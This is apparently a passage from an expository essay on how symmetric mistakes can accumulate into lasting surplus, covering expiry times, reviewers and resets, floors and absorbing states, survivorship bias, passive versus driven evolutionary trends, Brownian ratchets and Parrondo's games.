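The variance of the net stock at the plateau is therefore 240 + 5 = 245, so the actor holds 235 surplus units, give or take about 16. Expiry limits the spread as well as the average. If gains and losses both lasted 24 months, the net stock would average zero and typically be about 22 units away from it, however long the actor continued. In a fair random walk, where nothing expires, the spread would keep growing.

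Early data can't distinguish growth that will level off from growth that will continue for ever. In the version with exact lifetimes, the first two years look just as they would if no gain ever expired. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) faced the same problem in *Will It Survive?*, which followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects from the day each line was accepted until the end of 2025. With every contribution weighted equally, later edits had changed or deleted 24% of the lines from AI agents that developers supervise, 34.5% of human lines and 38% of Devin's. Most lines were still untouched, so the data can't show how long the average line lasts, or whether some lines last for ever.

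Half of the edits came within about 40 days, but the unedited lines had typically already lasted more than 200 days. An average over only the edited lines therefore leaves out the longest lifetimes, which matter most for accumulation.

The result also depends on what is counted. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, including third-party and machine-generated files raised the share of human lines that were modified from 30% to 50% but left the agents' share at 23%, so the gap grew from 7 to 27 percentage points. None of this code was acquired by mistake, and even a one-character edit counted as a modification. But if gains and losses had survival rates like these, the same choice would roughly quadruple the estimated drift.

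If the error rate is constant and lifetimes don't lengthen, steady growth requires some gains that never expire. Suppose 5% of the actor's gains are permanent, the other 95% still last 24 months on average, and no losses are permanent. The temporary gains level off at 228 units, while the permanent ones add half a unit a month indefinitely. The permanent gains take 38 years to catch up with the temporary ones, so a small share of permanent gains hardly matters over a few years but becomes the most important factor over a century.

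The error rate may not be constant, because an actor with more resources has more opportunities to make mistakes. If each surplus unit leads, on average, to more than one further mistaken acquisition before it expires, holdings can grow without limit even though no unit is permanent.

### Lifetimes with no finite average

In the intermediate case between a plateau and steady growth, every gain expires but the average lifetime is infinite. This happens when the chance of removal falls quickly enough with age. Suppose the chance that a gain outlasts $u$ months is $1/(1 + u)$. Half of all gains end within the first month. But a gain that has lasted nine months has an even chance of lasting another ten, and one that has lasted 99 months has an even chance of lasting another 100. The average lifetime in a sample of gains doesn't settle on a figure as the sample grows, because rare, extremely long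 lifetimes keep raising it.

The long-run form of Little's law needs a finite average lifetime, as Wolff emphasises, but Popov's formula works without one. The table shows how many gains are in force if 10 arrive each month.

| Chance that a gain outlasts $u$ months | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gains never expire) | 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| $1/\sqrt{1+u}$ (infinite average) | 52 | 200 | 673 |
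| $1/(1+u)$ (infinite average) | 26 | 48 | 71 |
| $e^{-u/24}$ (average of 24 months) | 94 | 238 | 240 |

In the two middle rows, growth slows but never stops. After ten years, both stocks are still smaller than the one that levels off at 240. The stock in the second row passes 240 after 14 years. The one in the third row would need about two billion years, so whether it has a plateau makes no practical difference. An infinite average lifetime is a concern only if long lifetimes are common enough to affect the stock within the period in question.

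Popov proved that an actor's stock can return to zero infinitely often even while its average grows without limit. With lifetimes as in the third row, this happens if gains arrive at random at an average rate of one a month or less. At any faster rate, the stock eventually rises above any given level and stays there. Popov also constructed other cases, including one in which the stock eventually stops falling below two but returns to exactly two infinitely often.

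### How the way of undoing gains changes the result

People can undo mistaken gains one by one, through a reviewer with limited time, or all at once. For simplicity, suppose that others restore the actor's mistaken losses immediately, so its surplus is the mistaken gains that haven't been undone. The actor still makes 10 mistaken acquisitions a month.

If each gain has its own chance of removal, independent of how many others there are, the surplus reaches a plateau. If that chance is 1 in 24 each month, the plateau is 240 units, because people then remove 10 units a month, as many as arrive. Total removals rise with the surplus, so doubling the error rate to 20 a month only doubles the plateau to 480.

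A reviewer who can remove only a fixed number of gains a month has no such automatic response. If the reviewer removes nine a month, the surplus grows by one a month without limit. If the oldest are removed first, every gain still expires eventually, but each lasts longer than the one before. A gain that arrives after ten years joins a backlog of 120 and lasts about 13 months, while one that arrives after 100 years lasts about 11 years.

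If the reviewer can remove more gains than arrive, the surplus levels off. When gains and removals both occur at random times, the average surplus is the arrival rate divided by the spare capacity. It is 5 units if the reviewer can remove 12 a month, 10 units for a capacity of 11, and 100 units for a capacity of 10.1. (At a capacity of exactly 10 the surplus still grows, though ever more slowly, because a reviewer with nothing to remove can't save the spare time for later.)

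A fixed review capacity can therefore look adequate for years and then fail suddenly. If 10 gains arrive each month and a reviewer can remove 15, the surplus averages 2 units. If the error rate doubles, 20 gains arrive each month, and the surplus grows by 5 a month and never levels off.

Periodic resets, such as the January key count, remove everything at once. *Stochastic clearing systems* (Stidham, 1974) analyses processes that build up and are cleared in this way. With a reset every 12 months, the actor's surplus climbs steadily from 0 to 120 and then drops back to 0, so it averages 60 over each cycle.

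Some organisations reset when the surplus reaches a certain size instead of on a fixed date. If gains arrive in a perfectly smooth stream, the average surplus is half that size. *The Stationary Distribution of a Stochastic Clearing Process* shows that, for a large class of these processes, irregular arrivals never raise the average above half.

Irregular reset dates raise the average surplus. If resets are equally likely at any moment and come once every 12 months on average, the average surplus is 120 units, compared with 60 when they come exactly every 12 months. There are just as many resets, but some intervals are much longer than a year, and the actor spends more of its time in the long ones.

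Even irregular resets prevent unlimited growth, and they also limit random wandering. Evans, Majumdar and Schehr (2019), in *Stochastic Resetting and Applications*, review models in which a randomly moving particle occasionally returns to a fixed point. Its position settles into a stable distribution instead of spreading out forever. In the careless key office, random resets every 50 weeks on average would keep the typical surplus or shortage at about 7 keys permanently, compared with 100 keys after 10,000 weeks without resets.

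Real resets miss some gains, and the long-run surplus depends on whether they miss the same ones every time. Suppose an annual count has a 90% chance of finding each surplus unit, and any unit it misses has the same chance of being found the next year. The surplus then settles into a cycle between about 133 units before each count and 13 after it. But if 10% of the gains never appear on the auditors' list, no count will find them, and the surplus left after each count grows by 12 units a year. Both counts find 90% of each year's new gains, so an auditor can't tell them apart from the first year's results alone.

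The table gives the result for each set of conditions. In the examples, the actor makes 10 errors of each kind a month, and others restore its mistaken losses immediately unless the row gives a different figure.

| Condition | Average net holdings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency × size × survival is equal for gains and losses | Stay level, while the spread around the average widens | No change if 90% of both survive |
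| The product is larger for gains | Grow steadily | +4 a month if 90% of gains and 50% of losses survive |
| The product is larger for losses | Shrink steadily | −4 a month if 50% of gains and 90% of losses survive |
| Every effect expires, and average lifetimes are finite | Level off at the error rate × the difference in average lifetimes | 235 if gains last 24 months and losses half a month |
| Every gain expires, but the average lifetime is infinite | Grow without limit, ever more slowly | 200 after 10 years and 673 after 100, if the chance of outlasting $u$ months is $1/\sqrt{1+u}$ |
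| A reviewer can remove fewer gains than arrive | Grow steadily | +1 a month if the reviewer removes 9 |
| A reviewer can remove more gains than arrive | Level off | 10 if the reviewer can remove 11 a month |
| A regular reset removes every gain | Rise and fall in a sawtooth | Between 0 and 120 with a yearly reset |
| A regular reset always misses the same gains | Rise and fall around a steadily growing level | +12 a year if 10% of gains are not on the list |

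## Floors, high-water marks and absorbing states

Often, unlike in most of the examples so far, how likely a loss is to last depends on how much the actor holds. An office with no keys can't return one by mistake, so a slip that would leave a well-stocked office one key short has no effect on an empty one. Zero is then a *floor*, a level that holdings cannot fall below but can rise from again.

People often call a floor a ratchet, but they also use the word when colleagues immediately reverse every loss, and when a rule fixes an allowance at the highest level ever reached. All three can turn symmetric errors into growth, but after 10,000 errors, reversing every loss produces about 60 times as much growth as either of the others.

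### How many losses each mechanism blocks

Suppose an actor starts with nothing and makes $n$ symmetric errors of one unit each. If nothing blocked its losses, its holdings would follow a fair random walk and average zero, with debts counted as negative holdings. Each blocked loss raises its holdings by one more unit relative to that walk, so its average holdings equal the average number of blocked losses.

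Colleagues who reverse every loss block half of all errors, so the average is $n/2$, or 5,000 after 10,000 errors. A floor blocks a loss only when the actor has nothing, which becomes rarer as its holdings spread upwards. An actor that makes 10,000 errors has nothing at the time of about 160 of them. About half of those are losses, so the floor blocks about 80. For large $n$, the number is approximately

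$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

Because of the square root, four times as many errors only double the average, to 160 after 40,000 errors.

A *high-water mark* is the highest level a quantity has reached so far. Suppose a ministry sets a department's staff allowance at the largest number of extra staff the department has ever had. The number of extra staff follows a fair walk, but the allowance never falls. On average, the allowance grows at the same rate as holdings above a floor, so it also reaches about 80 after 10,000 steps.

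The French mathematician Paul Lévy proved that the distance between a random walk and its own high-water mark behaves exactly like a walk with a floor at zero. On any single date, the holdings of an actor with a floor also have the same average as the high-water mark of a walk without one. The actor's holdings equal the largest net gain over any stretch of errors that runs up to the present. If the same errors happened in reverse order, that stretch would start at the beginning, and its net gain would be the high-water mark. For example, the errors up, down, down, up, up take an actor with a floor through 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2. In reverse order and without a floor, they take it through 1, 2, 1, 0 and 1, so the high-water mark is also 2. Fair errors are equally likely to come in either order, so the holdings and the high-water mark have the same distribution.

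| What happens to losses | Average after 10,000 fair errors | Average after 40,000 fair errors | Average after 10,000 errors if only 49% are gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocks them | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| Colleagues reverse each one at once | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4,900 |
| A floor blocks them at zero | 80 | 160 | 24 |
| They leave the high-water mark unchanged | 80 | 160 | 24 |

The last column shows how weak a floor is. A slight bias towards losses makes almost no difference if colleagues reverse every loss, but with a floor it makes average holdings level off at 24.5 units, however long the actor continues.

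A floor doesn't make gains permanent either. Holdings that follow a fair random walk above a floor always return to zero eventually, and after 10,000 errors about one actor in ten has 12 units or fewer. The staff allowance has the same average but never falls.

### Gambler's ruin

Unlike an actor at a floor, a dissolved agency or a gambler with no money and no credit can't start again. For them, zero is an *absorbing state*, one that is never left once entered. In the standard model, *gambler's ruin*, a gambler starts with $k$ units, bets one unit at a time on a fair coin, and stops at either 0 or some target $N$. For an institution, the target might be a size at which nobody can close it down.

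The gambler reaches the target with probability $k/N$, which is 10% when $k = 10$ and $N = 100$. For the same reason, a yard-sale trader's chance of ending up with all the money equals the trader's starting share. Of 1,000 such gamblers, about 100 finish with 100 units each and about 900 are ruined, so together they still have about 10,000 units.

If zero is a floor instead, every one of the 1,000 eventually reaches 100. As in the earlier variance calculation, each fair step adds 1 to the average square of the holdings, so going from 10 to 100 takes $N^2 - k^2$ = 9,900 steps on average, provided that an actor with nothing always gains at its next step. If it can also make a loss that has no effect, it sometimes stays at the floor for longer, and the average is 9,990.

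Small biases matter a great deal here. If each error is a gain with probability $p$ and a loss with probability $q$, the chance of reaching the target before ruin is

$$\frac{1-(q/p)^k}{1-(q/p)^N}.$$

The table uses this formula for $k = 10$ and $N = 100$, and adds the average time to reach the target if zero is only a floor.

| Share of errors that are gains | Chance of reaching 100 if zero is absorbing | Average steps to reach 100 if zero is a floor |
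|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1 in 80 million | 29 billion |
| 49% | 0.9% | 63,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 9,990 |
| 51% | 34% | 3,700 |
| 55% | 87% | 890 |

With a floor, the actor is certain to reach the target eventually in every row, but this matters little in practice when the average wait is 29 billion steps.

An absorbing state can also undo the advantage of gains that last longer than losses. In an earlier example, 52% of mistaken gains and 48% of mistaken losses survived, so holdings drifted upwards. If others reverse the remaining errors immediately, an actor that starts with 10 units still has a 45% chance of hitting zero at some point, compared with 2% for one that starts with 50. The smaller actor is more likely to run out before the drift has added much to its holdings.

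### Looking only at survivors

Suppose 1,000 actors start with 10 units each, make fair errors, and disappear for good if they reach zero. This time there is no target at which they stop. After 10,000 errors each, about 920 have disappeared. Because the errors are fair, the average over all 1,000 is still 10 units. The 80 survivors therefore hold all 10,000 units, or about 125 each. After 40,000 errors each, about 40 survivors hold 250 units each.

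Anyone who studied only the survivors would see holdings grow more than tenfold, although nothing favoured gains over losses. Even a complete log of the survivors' errors would mislead, because about 50.6% of them would be gains. In a log of 800,000 errors, that excess is more than ten times what chance would normally produce if the errors were fair, so it would look like a small but unmistakable bias towards gains. The auditor can correct this only by finding the records of the actors that disappeared and counting each of those actors as a zero.

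With an absorbing state, survivors' average holdings grow with the square root of the number of errors, as holdings above a floor do. The survivors' average rises because fewer actors share an unchanged total, whereas a floor increases the population's total by cancelling losses.

### The drunkard's walk in evolution

Biologists have long faced the same problem of explaining why an average has risen. The earliest organisms were single cells, and some of their descendants are whales. Evolution may favour complexity, or life may have started so close to the minimum possible complexity that it could only spread upward.

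The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued for the second explanation in his book *Full House* (1996). *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility* retells his argument, comparing evolution to a drunkard's random walk beside a wall. An organism simpler than a bacterium can't live, so the wall blocks random changes towards simplicity, and average complexity rises without selection for it. Gould used the same reasoning against Cope's rule, which holds that most lineages evolve towards larger bodies. According to *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, a critical account, he also treated bacteria as still the most typical form of life. That is consistent with a floor, because a floored actor's most likely holding is still zero even after 10,000 errors have raised the average to 80.

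*Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea, 1996) distinguishes two kinds of trend. In a *passive* trend, increases and decreases are equally common within lineages, and the average rises only because of a lower boundary, or floor. In a *driven* trend, increases are more common than decreases. McShea simulated both, starting each run from a single lineage. At every step, each lineage could become more or less complex, split or die out, with fixed probabilities, and the program cancelled any change that would have crossed a boundary. Average complexity rose with a floor and no bias toward increases, and also with a bias and no floor, so a rising average alone isn't enough to identify the cause. With neither, some lineages still became more complex, but the average didn't change.

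McShea's tests use other differences to distinguish a bias from a floor. One is whether the minimum rises. A strong bias raises the simplest lineages along with the rest, while a floor leaves some of them where they started. But a stable or falling minimum doesn't rule out a bias. Suppose 1,000 independent walkers with no floor gain an average of 0.01 units per step. After 10,000 steps, their average is 100 units above the start, but the lowest is typically about 224 units below it. The test also requires a growing number of lineages, because if many die out, the minimum is likely to rise in either kind of trend.

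McShea also recommends comparing descendants with their ancestors. A passive trend should produce as many decreases as increases when the ancestors are far from the floor. The same test would work on the key offices. If a floor at zero is the only cause, offices with 100 keys are as likely to lose one next week as to gain one, but if colleagues reverse every loss, those offices keep gaining keys. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that the starting point matters because the descendants of a very simple ancestor will probably be more complex than it was, whether or not the trend is passive.

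The third test uses *skewness*, which measures how much longer one tail of a distribution is than the other. A floor and a bias can both give a whole group a long tail of complex species. But if the floor is the only cause, the distribution within a subgroup far from it should be roughly symmetrical, whereas a bias that acts on every lineage should skew the subgroup too.

### Ammonoids

*Evolution of Complexity in Paleozoic Ammonoid Sutures* (Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva, 1999) contains the most thorough early use of all three tests. Ammonoids were molluscs whose coiled shells were divided into chambers, and a suture is the line where a chamber wall met the shell. Some sutures were almost straight, and others had folds within folds. Saunders and colleagues scored 588 genera on an index that starts at 1 for the simplest possible suture. A living nautilus scores about 1.3. Over 140 million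 years, the average score rose by 1,600%.

They also compared 475 pairs of ancestral and descendant genera.

| Pairs compared | Descendant more complex | Descendant less complex | Change below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 160 early pairs, mostly close to the floor | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| 310 later pairs | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| The 71 later pairs with scores above 10 | 71% | 23% | 6% |

The early pairs are weak evidence, because a genus with a score near 1 can hardly become simpler. The 71 pairs far from the floor are a better test. Their excess of increases was larger than in the other groups, whereas it should have faded if the floor had caused the trend. The increases were also larger than the decreases. In eight later subgroups, the average increase was 59% and the average decrease was 21%, less than the 37% needed to cancel a 59% increase. Seven of these subgroups had a long tail towards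 complexity and the eighth was symmetrical, which again suggests a driven trend.

The minimum also rose, from 1.2 to 2.6 over most of the period and then abruptly to about 7. The last jump came with the mass extinction 250 million years ago, which only two of the genera survived, with scores of 57.8 and 7.7. The average score fell from about 32 to 18 in the same event. Because the minimum rose while ammonoids as a whole became simpler, the jump isn't evidence of a drive. McShea's first test fails in this situation.

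Mass extinctions generally removed complex ammonoids, possibly because their elaborate sutures weakened the chamber walls and kept them out of deep water. Each time, the trend toward complexity resumed from a lower level. A bias within lineages can therefore oppose a bias in survival for a very long time.

Boyajian and Lutz (1992) had instead concluded that the trend in the same group, the ammonoids, was passive. They measured the sutures by their fractal dimension, which reflects how deeply curves are nested within curves. The choice of complexity measure can evidently affect whether a trend looks driven.

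### Body size

If the floor alone explained Cope's rule, new species well above the minimum size should be smaller than their ancestors as often as larger. In *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution*, Alroy (1998) tested this on North American fossil mammals, estimating the weights of 1,534 species from tooth size. For 779 of them, Alroy could pick an older species in the same genus as a probable ancestor. The newer species were 9.1% heavier on average, and were larger in 442 of the 779 pairs (56.7%).

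Many of the supposed ancestors were probably the wrong species. Alroy argued that such mistakes would push the average difference towards zero, so they can't have created it. To check that the difference arose within lineages, Alroy matched the newer species with randomly drawn older ones, keeping similar gaps in time and similar differences in size, regardless of direction. In 10,000 repetitions, the average increase was only about 2%.

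This small bias could account for most of the growth trend in mammals. Paired species were 2.6 million years apart on average, so the bias amounts to growth of about 3.3% per million years. Mammals as a whole grew by about 3.9% per million years, and the difference between the two rates is within the margin of error.

The minimum size of these mammals never rose, so the trend would have looked passive by McShea's first test alone. Alroy found that the tendency to evolve larger bodies was close to zero among small mammals and strongest at around 75 kg, so the smallest species stayed small while larger ones kept getting larger. A floor would have the opposite pattern of effects, because it affects only species close to it.

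The bias also doesn't explain the sudden increase in mammal size after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. The average mammal in the data weighed 150 grams in the last million years before the extinction and about 1 kilogram in the first million years after it, a jump that would have been impossible at the ordinary rate. Alroy suggests that chance or a short-term change in the underlying tendency might explain it, and adds that the data are compatible with the idea that the extinction of large land animals left room for bigger mammals.

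*Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* covers 17,208 genera over 542 million years. Their average volume grew 150-fold, while the minimum fell somewhat and the maximum rose more than 100,000-fold. Random drift from a small starting size can't produce this pattern, so a floor doesn't seem to have been the main cause. A general bias within lineages doesn't seem to have been the main cause either, since there was no sign that selection for larger size was widespread and persistent. Most of the increase in the average came from some classes of animals producing many more genera than others. An average can thus rise because the larger members of a population multiply faster, even if each stays the same size.

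### Objections to the tests

Two of the tests can give conflicting results on the same data. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (Li, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2023) examines the backbones of 1,136 living mammal species. A backbone counted as more complex if it had more vertebrae or if they were spread more evenly across its regions. Increases in complexity were significantly more common than decreases, and they were larger, which suggests a driven trend.

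Li and colleagues then divided the trend into a driven and a passive part, using a method like the one Wang (2001) introduced in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*. The method calculates how much of the whole group's skewness comes from skewness within its subgroups, which is the driven part. For the measures of backbone complexity, this was only 25% to 32%, so the trend appeared mostly passive. The comparison of ancestors and descendants may be the weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues had no fossils in their sample and estimated the ancestors from living species, which is unreliable when there has been a trend. But the skewness test can understate the driven part if subgroups differ in how variable they are.

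*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) points out that researchers can't always tell a weak drive from a passive trend. It avoids this problem by switching natural selection on and off in a computer simulation, which is impossible with fossils.

Researchers can introduce a bias when they try to avoid the effect of the floor. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* follows a rule, attributed to McShea, of using only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant are above the average. Suppose the average is 10 and an ancestor at 11 is equally likely to have a descendant at 14 or at 8. The rule keeps the pair with the increase and drops the pair with the decrease, so even a fair process will show more increases than decreases. The distortion is small if most ancestors are far above the cut-off, but it always favours the conclusion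 that the trend is driven.

Selecting pairs by the ancestor's value alone avoids this, but it creates the opposite problem if measurements are imprecise. Some ancestors will qualify only because an error raised their measured value, and their descendants will tend to look simpler by comparison. Alroy had to correct for a similar effect in the mammal data before testing whether large species grew faster than small ones.

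The term "passive" is also disputed. In *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, Mix (2022) objects that it wrongly suggests nothing is happening, although random processes change populations too. He prefers to ask whether the changes are consistently biased over some period and group. He also warns against treating the size of a trend as a measure of the strength of selection for a trait, because a trait can spread when it is linked to something else that helps its bearers survive.

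The term "driven" covers both directional bias and unequal persistence, which is the main limitation for the question of accumulation. Fossil hunters find only species that lasted long enough to leave fossils. In Alroy's data, 57% of new species were larger than their supposed ancestors and 43% were not. Evolution may have produced larger species more often, or it may have produced equal numbers of larger and smaller ones, with the larger ones 1.3 times as likely to last long enough for someone to find them.

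## Why asymmetry alone does not make a ratchet turn

The examples so far depend on something that undoes losses more reliably than gains, but they don't explain what keeps it working. Physicists have studied a version of that question since 1912, when Marian Smoluchowski described a tiny machine and explained why it would not turn random motion into steady motion, even though it seems certain to. Richard Feynman later made the machine famous in his lectures.

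An axle has paddles at one end and a toothed wheel at the other, and gas surrounds the whole device. Molecules hit the paddles at random and push them equally often in both directions. A pawl, a small catch on a spring, presses against the wheel. Each tooth has a gentle slope that can push the pawl up as the wheel turns forward, and a steep face that stops the wheel from turning back. It seems that the wheel must creep forward and could even lift a small weight.

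Such a machine would do work using only the heat of a gas at one temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. *Brownian motors* (Reimann, 2001) gives Smoluchowski's explanation of why it fails. Molecular impacts are so weak that they can move only a very small, soft pawl, and heat makes such a pawl jump about too. The pawl sometimes lifts clear of the teeth, which lets the wheel slip back.

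### Why a better pawl does not help

Tu (2008), in *Efficiency at maximum power of Feynman's ratchet as a heat engine*, sets out Feynman's calculation. With no weight attached, the wheel needs an energy $\epsilon$ to push the pawl over a tooth, and gets it from the gas around the paddles, at temperature $T_1$. The pawl needs the same energy to lift clear of a tooth by itself, and gets it from its own surroundings, at temperature $T_2$. The chance that random motion supplies an energy $\epsilon$ at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{-\epsilon/T}$, with temperature expressed in units of energy. The wheel therefore moves at the rates

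$$\text{forward: } r_0\,e^{-\epsilon/T_1} \qquad\qquad \text{backward: } r_0\,e^{-\epsilon/T_2},$$

where $r_0$ is the number of attempts per second. The two rates are equal whenever the temperatures are.

Suppose there are a million attempts a second and $\epsilon$ is five times the temperature. The wheel then advances about 6,700 times a second and slips back equally often. Doubling $\epsilon$ with a stiffer spring cuts both rates to about 45 a second, because the pawl becomes harder both to lift and to push aside. Cooling the pawl to half the temperature of the gas makes the wheel turn forward, because the backward rate falls to about 45 a second while the forward rate stays the same. If the pawl is warmer than the gas, the wheel turns backward.

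The cold pawl doesn't break the second law. Heat flows from the warm gas to the pawl, and the machine turns a little of it into work, as any heat engine does. The rest of the heat warms the pawl, so the wheel would gradually stop unless something kept cooling the pawl.

*Experimental realization of Feynman's ratchet* (Bang, Pan and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a glass bead less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The bead floated in water at 296 K, and its movement along a line represented the turning of the wheel. Nineteen focused laser spots produced either a flat track, representing a lifted pawl, or a row of sawteeth, representing an engaged one. A computer switched between the two at random, with probabilities that depended on the bead's position and the temperature chosen for the pawl. The table gives the bead's average movement over 50 one-minute runs.

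| Temperature of the pawl | Average movement of the bead |
|---|---|
| 30 K | 2.1 ± 0.6 micrometres forward |
| 296 K, the same as the water | 0.1 ± 0.9 micrometres backward |
| 3,000 K | 4.5 ± 0.9 micrometres backward |

The teeth were equally lopsided in all three cases, so their shape alone did not determine whether the bead moved or in which direction. In Physics World's *Feynman's ratchet is built at last using 19 optical tweezers*, the physicist Ignacio Martínez called the device an "experimental simulation" rather than a real engine, because the pawl and its temperature existed only in the computer. The switching rule also guarantees in theory that the bead does not move on average at equal temperatures, so the middle row mainly checks the apparatus.

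### A test for any system that changes at random

The same reasoning applies to any system that jumps between states at fixed rates. Such a system satisfies *detailed balance* if, once it has settled down, each transition happens as often as its reverse, so there is no net circulation. Under *Kolmogorov's criterion*, detailed balance holds exactly when, for every loop of states, the product of the rates is the same in both directions.

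Take a system with three states, X, Y and Z.

| Transition | Rate per day | Rate of the reverse transition per day |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 2 | 1 |
| Y to Z | 3 | 2 |
| Z to X | 1 | 3 |

No transition has the same rate as its reverse, and two of the three are faster in the forward direction. But the forward rates and the reverse rates both multiply to 6, so there is no net circulation. The system spends ⅙ of its time in X, ⅓ in Y and ½ in Z. On average, it therefore goes from X to Y ⅓ times a day (⅙ × 2) and from Y to X equally often (⅓ × 1). The other two pairs balance in the same way.

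If the rate from Z to X rises from 1 to 2, the forward product becomes 12 while the backward product stays at 6. The system now spends 5/21 of its time in X and 7/21 in Y. It goes from X to Y 10/21 times a day and back 7/21 times. The difference is 3/21 a day, or one net circuit a week.

Jarzynski and Mazonka (1999), in *Feynman's ratchet and pawl*, reduced Feynman's machine to six states, with three positions of the wheel for each tooth and a pawl that is either engaged or lifted. To advance by one tooth, the wheel climbs two steps up the gentle slope, the pawl lifts, the wheel moves on, and the pawl drops behind the next tooth. Only the two climbing steps need energy, an amount $a$ each, and the gas supplies it. To go back round the same loop, the pawl has to lift when the wheel is at the bottom of the slope and press down again when it is at the top. Those two steps also need an energy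 $a$ each, but it comes from the pawl's surroundings. The products are

$$\tfrac18\,e^{-2a/T_\text{gas}} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac18\,e^{-2a/T_\text{pawl}},$$

which are equal only if the temperatures are.

Kolmogorov's criterion detects circulation, not a large stock. *The derivation of Markov processes that violate detailed balance* (2017) points out that detailed balance can fail only if there is a loop. *Spectral signature of nonequilibrium conditions* (2011) gives the example of three states in a row, where the system can reach the third only through the second. Such a row satisfies detailed balance whatever the rates are.

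The number of surplus keys in an office also forms a row of states if it changes by one key at a time. In the earlier example, with 10 new keys a month and a plateau of about 240, the stock at the plateau goes from 240 to 241 as often as it goes from 241 to 240. An actor can therefore accumulate a large stock and still pass the test.

But the result changes if the records show how each key moved. When more than one route connects two states, detailed balance has to hold on each route separately. Surplus keys come in through the clerk's mistakes and go out through inspections, and inspectors don't hand out surplus keys. So even when the stock is level, about ten keys a month move from the building's management to the office through mistakes and back through inspections, and the stock stays level only as long as the inspections continue.

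### The flashing ratchet

A ratchet can work at a single temperature if something switches its teeth on and off. Suppose particles sit in a row of valleys, each one unit long. From the bottom of a valley, the nearest peak is 0.2 units away on the right, up a steep side, and 0.8 units away on the left, up a gentle one. When the teeth are off, the ground is flat and the particles wander equally in both directions. When the teeth come back on, each particle slides to the bottom of whichever valley it is in. *Engines at molecular scales* explains that the timing has to let many particles get past the near peak but few past the far one.

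If the particles typically wander 0.2 units while the teeth are off, about 16% pass the near peak and only 0.003% pass the far one, so each flash moves the particles an average of 0.16 units to the right. With a pause one-sixteenth as long, they typically wander only 0.05 units, and hardly any pass either peak. With a pause four times as long, each flash moves them 0.29 units on average, but flashes are far less frequent.

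The energy comes from switching the teeth on and off. Turning on the teeth under a particle that has wandered onto a slope raises the particle's energy, which it then loses as heat while it slides down. Feynman's pawl also turns the teeth on and off when it drops and lifts. But if the pawl is as warm as the gas, it rarely presses down when the wheel is high on a tooth, because that takes energy, and this exactly cancels the drift that the switching would otherwise cause. Jarzynski and Mazonka show that an infinitely hot pawl, which drops wherever the wheel happens to be, is a flashing ratchet. It drives the wheel over the steep faces, in the direction the pawl is meant to block.

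In *Realization of a feedback controlled flashing ratchet* (2008), Lopez, Kuwada and colleagues used glass beads 0.9 micrometres wide, floating in water, as the particles. They swept a laser along a line to create ten teeth, each 1.74 micrometres long, and switched the teeth on and off with a period of about 0.7 seconds. A bead moved at an average of 0.068 ± 0.01 micrometres a second. When they reversed the teeth, it moved at 0.074 micrometres a second in the opposite direction.

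This drift was weak compared with the noise. At the diffusion rate they measured, a bead on a flat track would typically wander about 7 micrometres in a minute. They therefore had to follow the bead over a total of more than 400 teeth. They also tried a version in which a computer tracked the bead and turned on the teeth only when they would push it forward. The bead then moved about ten times as fast, at 0.7 micrometres a second.

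In *Asymmetry-controlled resonant transport in a Brownian flashing ratchet*, Mandal, Chakraborty and Chaudhuri (2026) calculated how the drift depends on switching speed when the teeth go on and off at random and are on half the time. Symmetrical teeth produce no drift at any speed. With lopsided teeth, the drift vanishes when switching is very slow or very fast and is greatest in between. For moderately lopsided teeth, their formula implies that switching ten times faster or slower than the best speed leaves about 38% of the maximum drift, and a hundred times faster or slower leaves about 5%.

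Reimann concludes that a ratchet of this kind needs both an asymmetry and something that keeps the system away from thermal equilibrium. Together they nearly always produce a drift, but its direction is often hard to predict and can reverse when a single quantity changes.

A device driven strongly enough doesn't need randomness to move in one direction. In *From Brownian to Deterministic Motor Movement in a DNA-Based Molecular Rotor* (2024), Rothfischer, Vogt and colleagues applied a switching electric field to tiny rotors made of folded DNA. The rotors relied on random motion to turn in a weak field, but behaved like ordinary electric motors in a strong one. So even when a device with ratchet-like asymmetry moves in one direction, random errors may not be the cause.

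### Parrondo's games

In 1996 the physicist Juan Parrondo turned the flashing ratchet into a pair of betting games. The player wins or loses one unit in each round. In game A, which corresponds to the flat track, the player wins with probability 49.5%. In game B, which corresponds to the teeth, the probability is 9.5% if the player's capital is a multiple of three and 74.5% otherwise. Each probability is half a percentage point lower than it would be in a fair game, which has the same effect as a small weight on the wheel.

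A player who sticks to either game loses money in the long run, but one who tosses a fair coin before each round to choose between them makes money. Kolmogorov's criterion shows why. The chance of winning depends only on the remainder when the player's capital is divided by three, so there are three states in a loop, and three wins in a row take the player once round it. In the mixed game, the chance of winning is the average of the chances in A and B, which is 29.5% when the capital is a multiple of three and 62% otherwise.

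| Game | Product of the chances of winning | Product of the chances of losing | Average result of 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495³ = 0.121 | 0.505³ = 0.129 | −10 |
| B | 0.095 × 0.745² = 0.053 | 0.905 × 0.255² = 0.059 | −9 |
| A or B at random | 0.295 × 0.62² = 0.113 | 0.705 × 0.38² = 0.102 | +16 |

When the player plays only B, 38.4% of the rounds start at a multiple of three, where the player is very likely to lose. Rounds of game A randomize the player's capital and reduce that share to 34.5%. The player then wins about 52% of the rounds of B, which more than makes up for the losses in A. The order of the games matters, however. Repeating two rounds of A followed by two of B also wins, but alternating single rounds loses.

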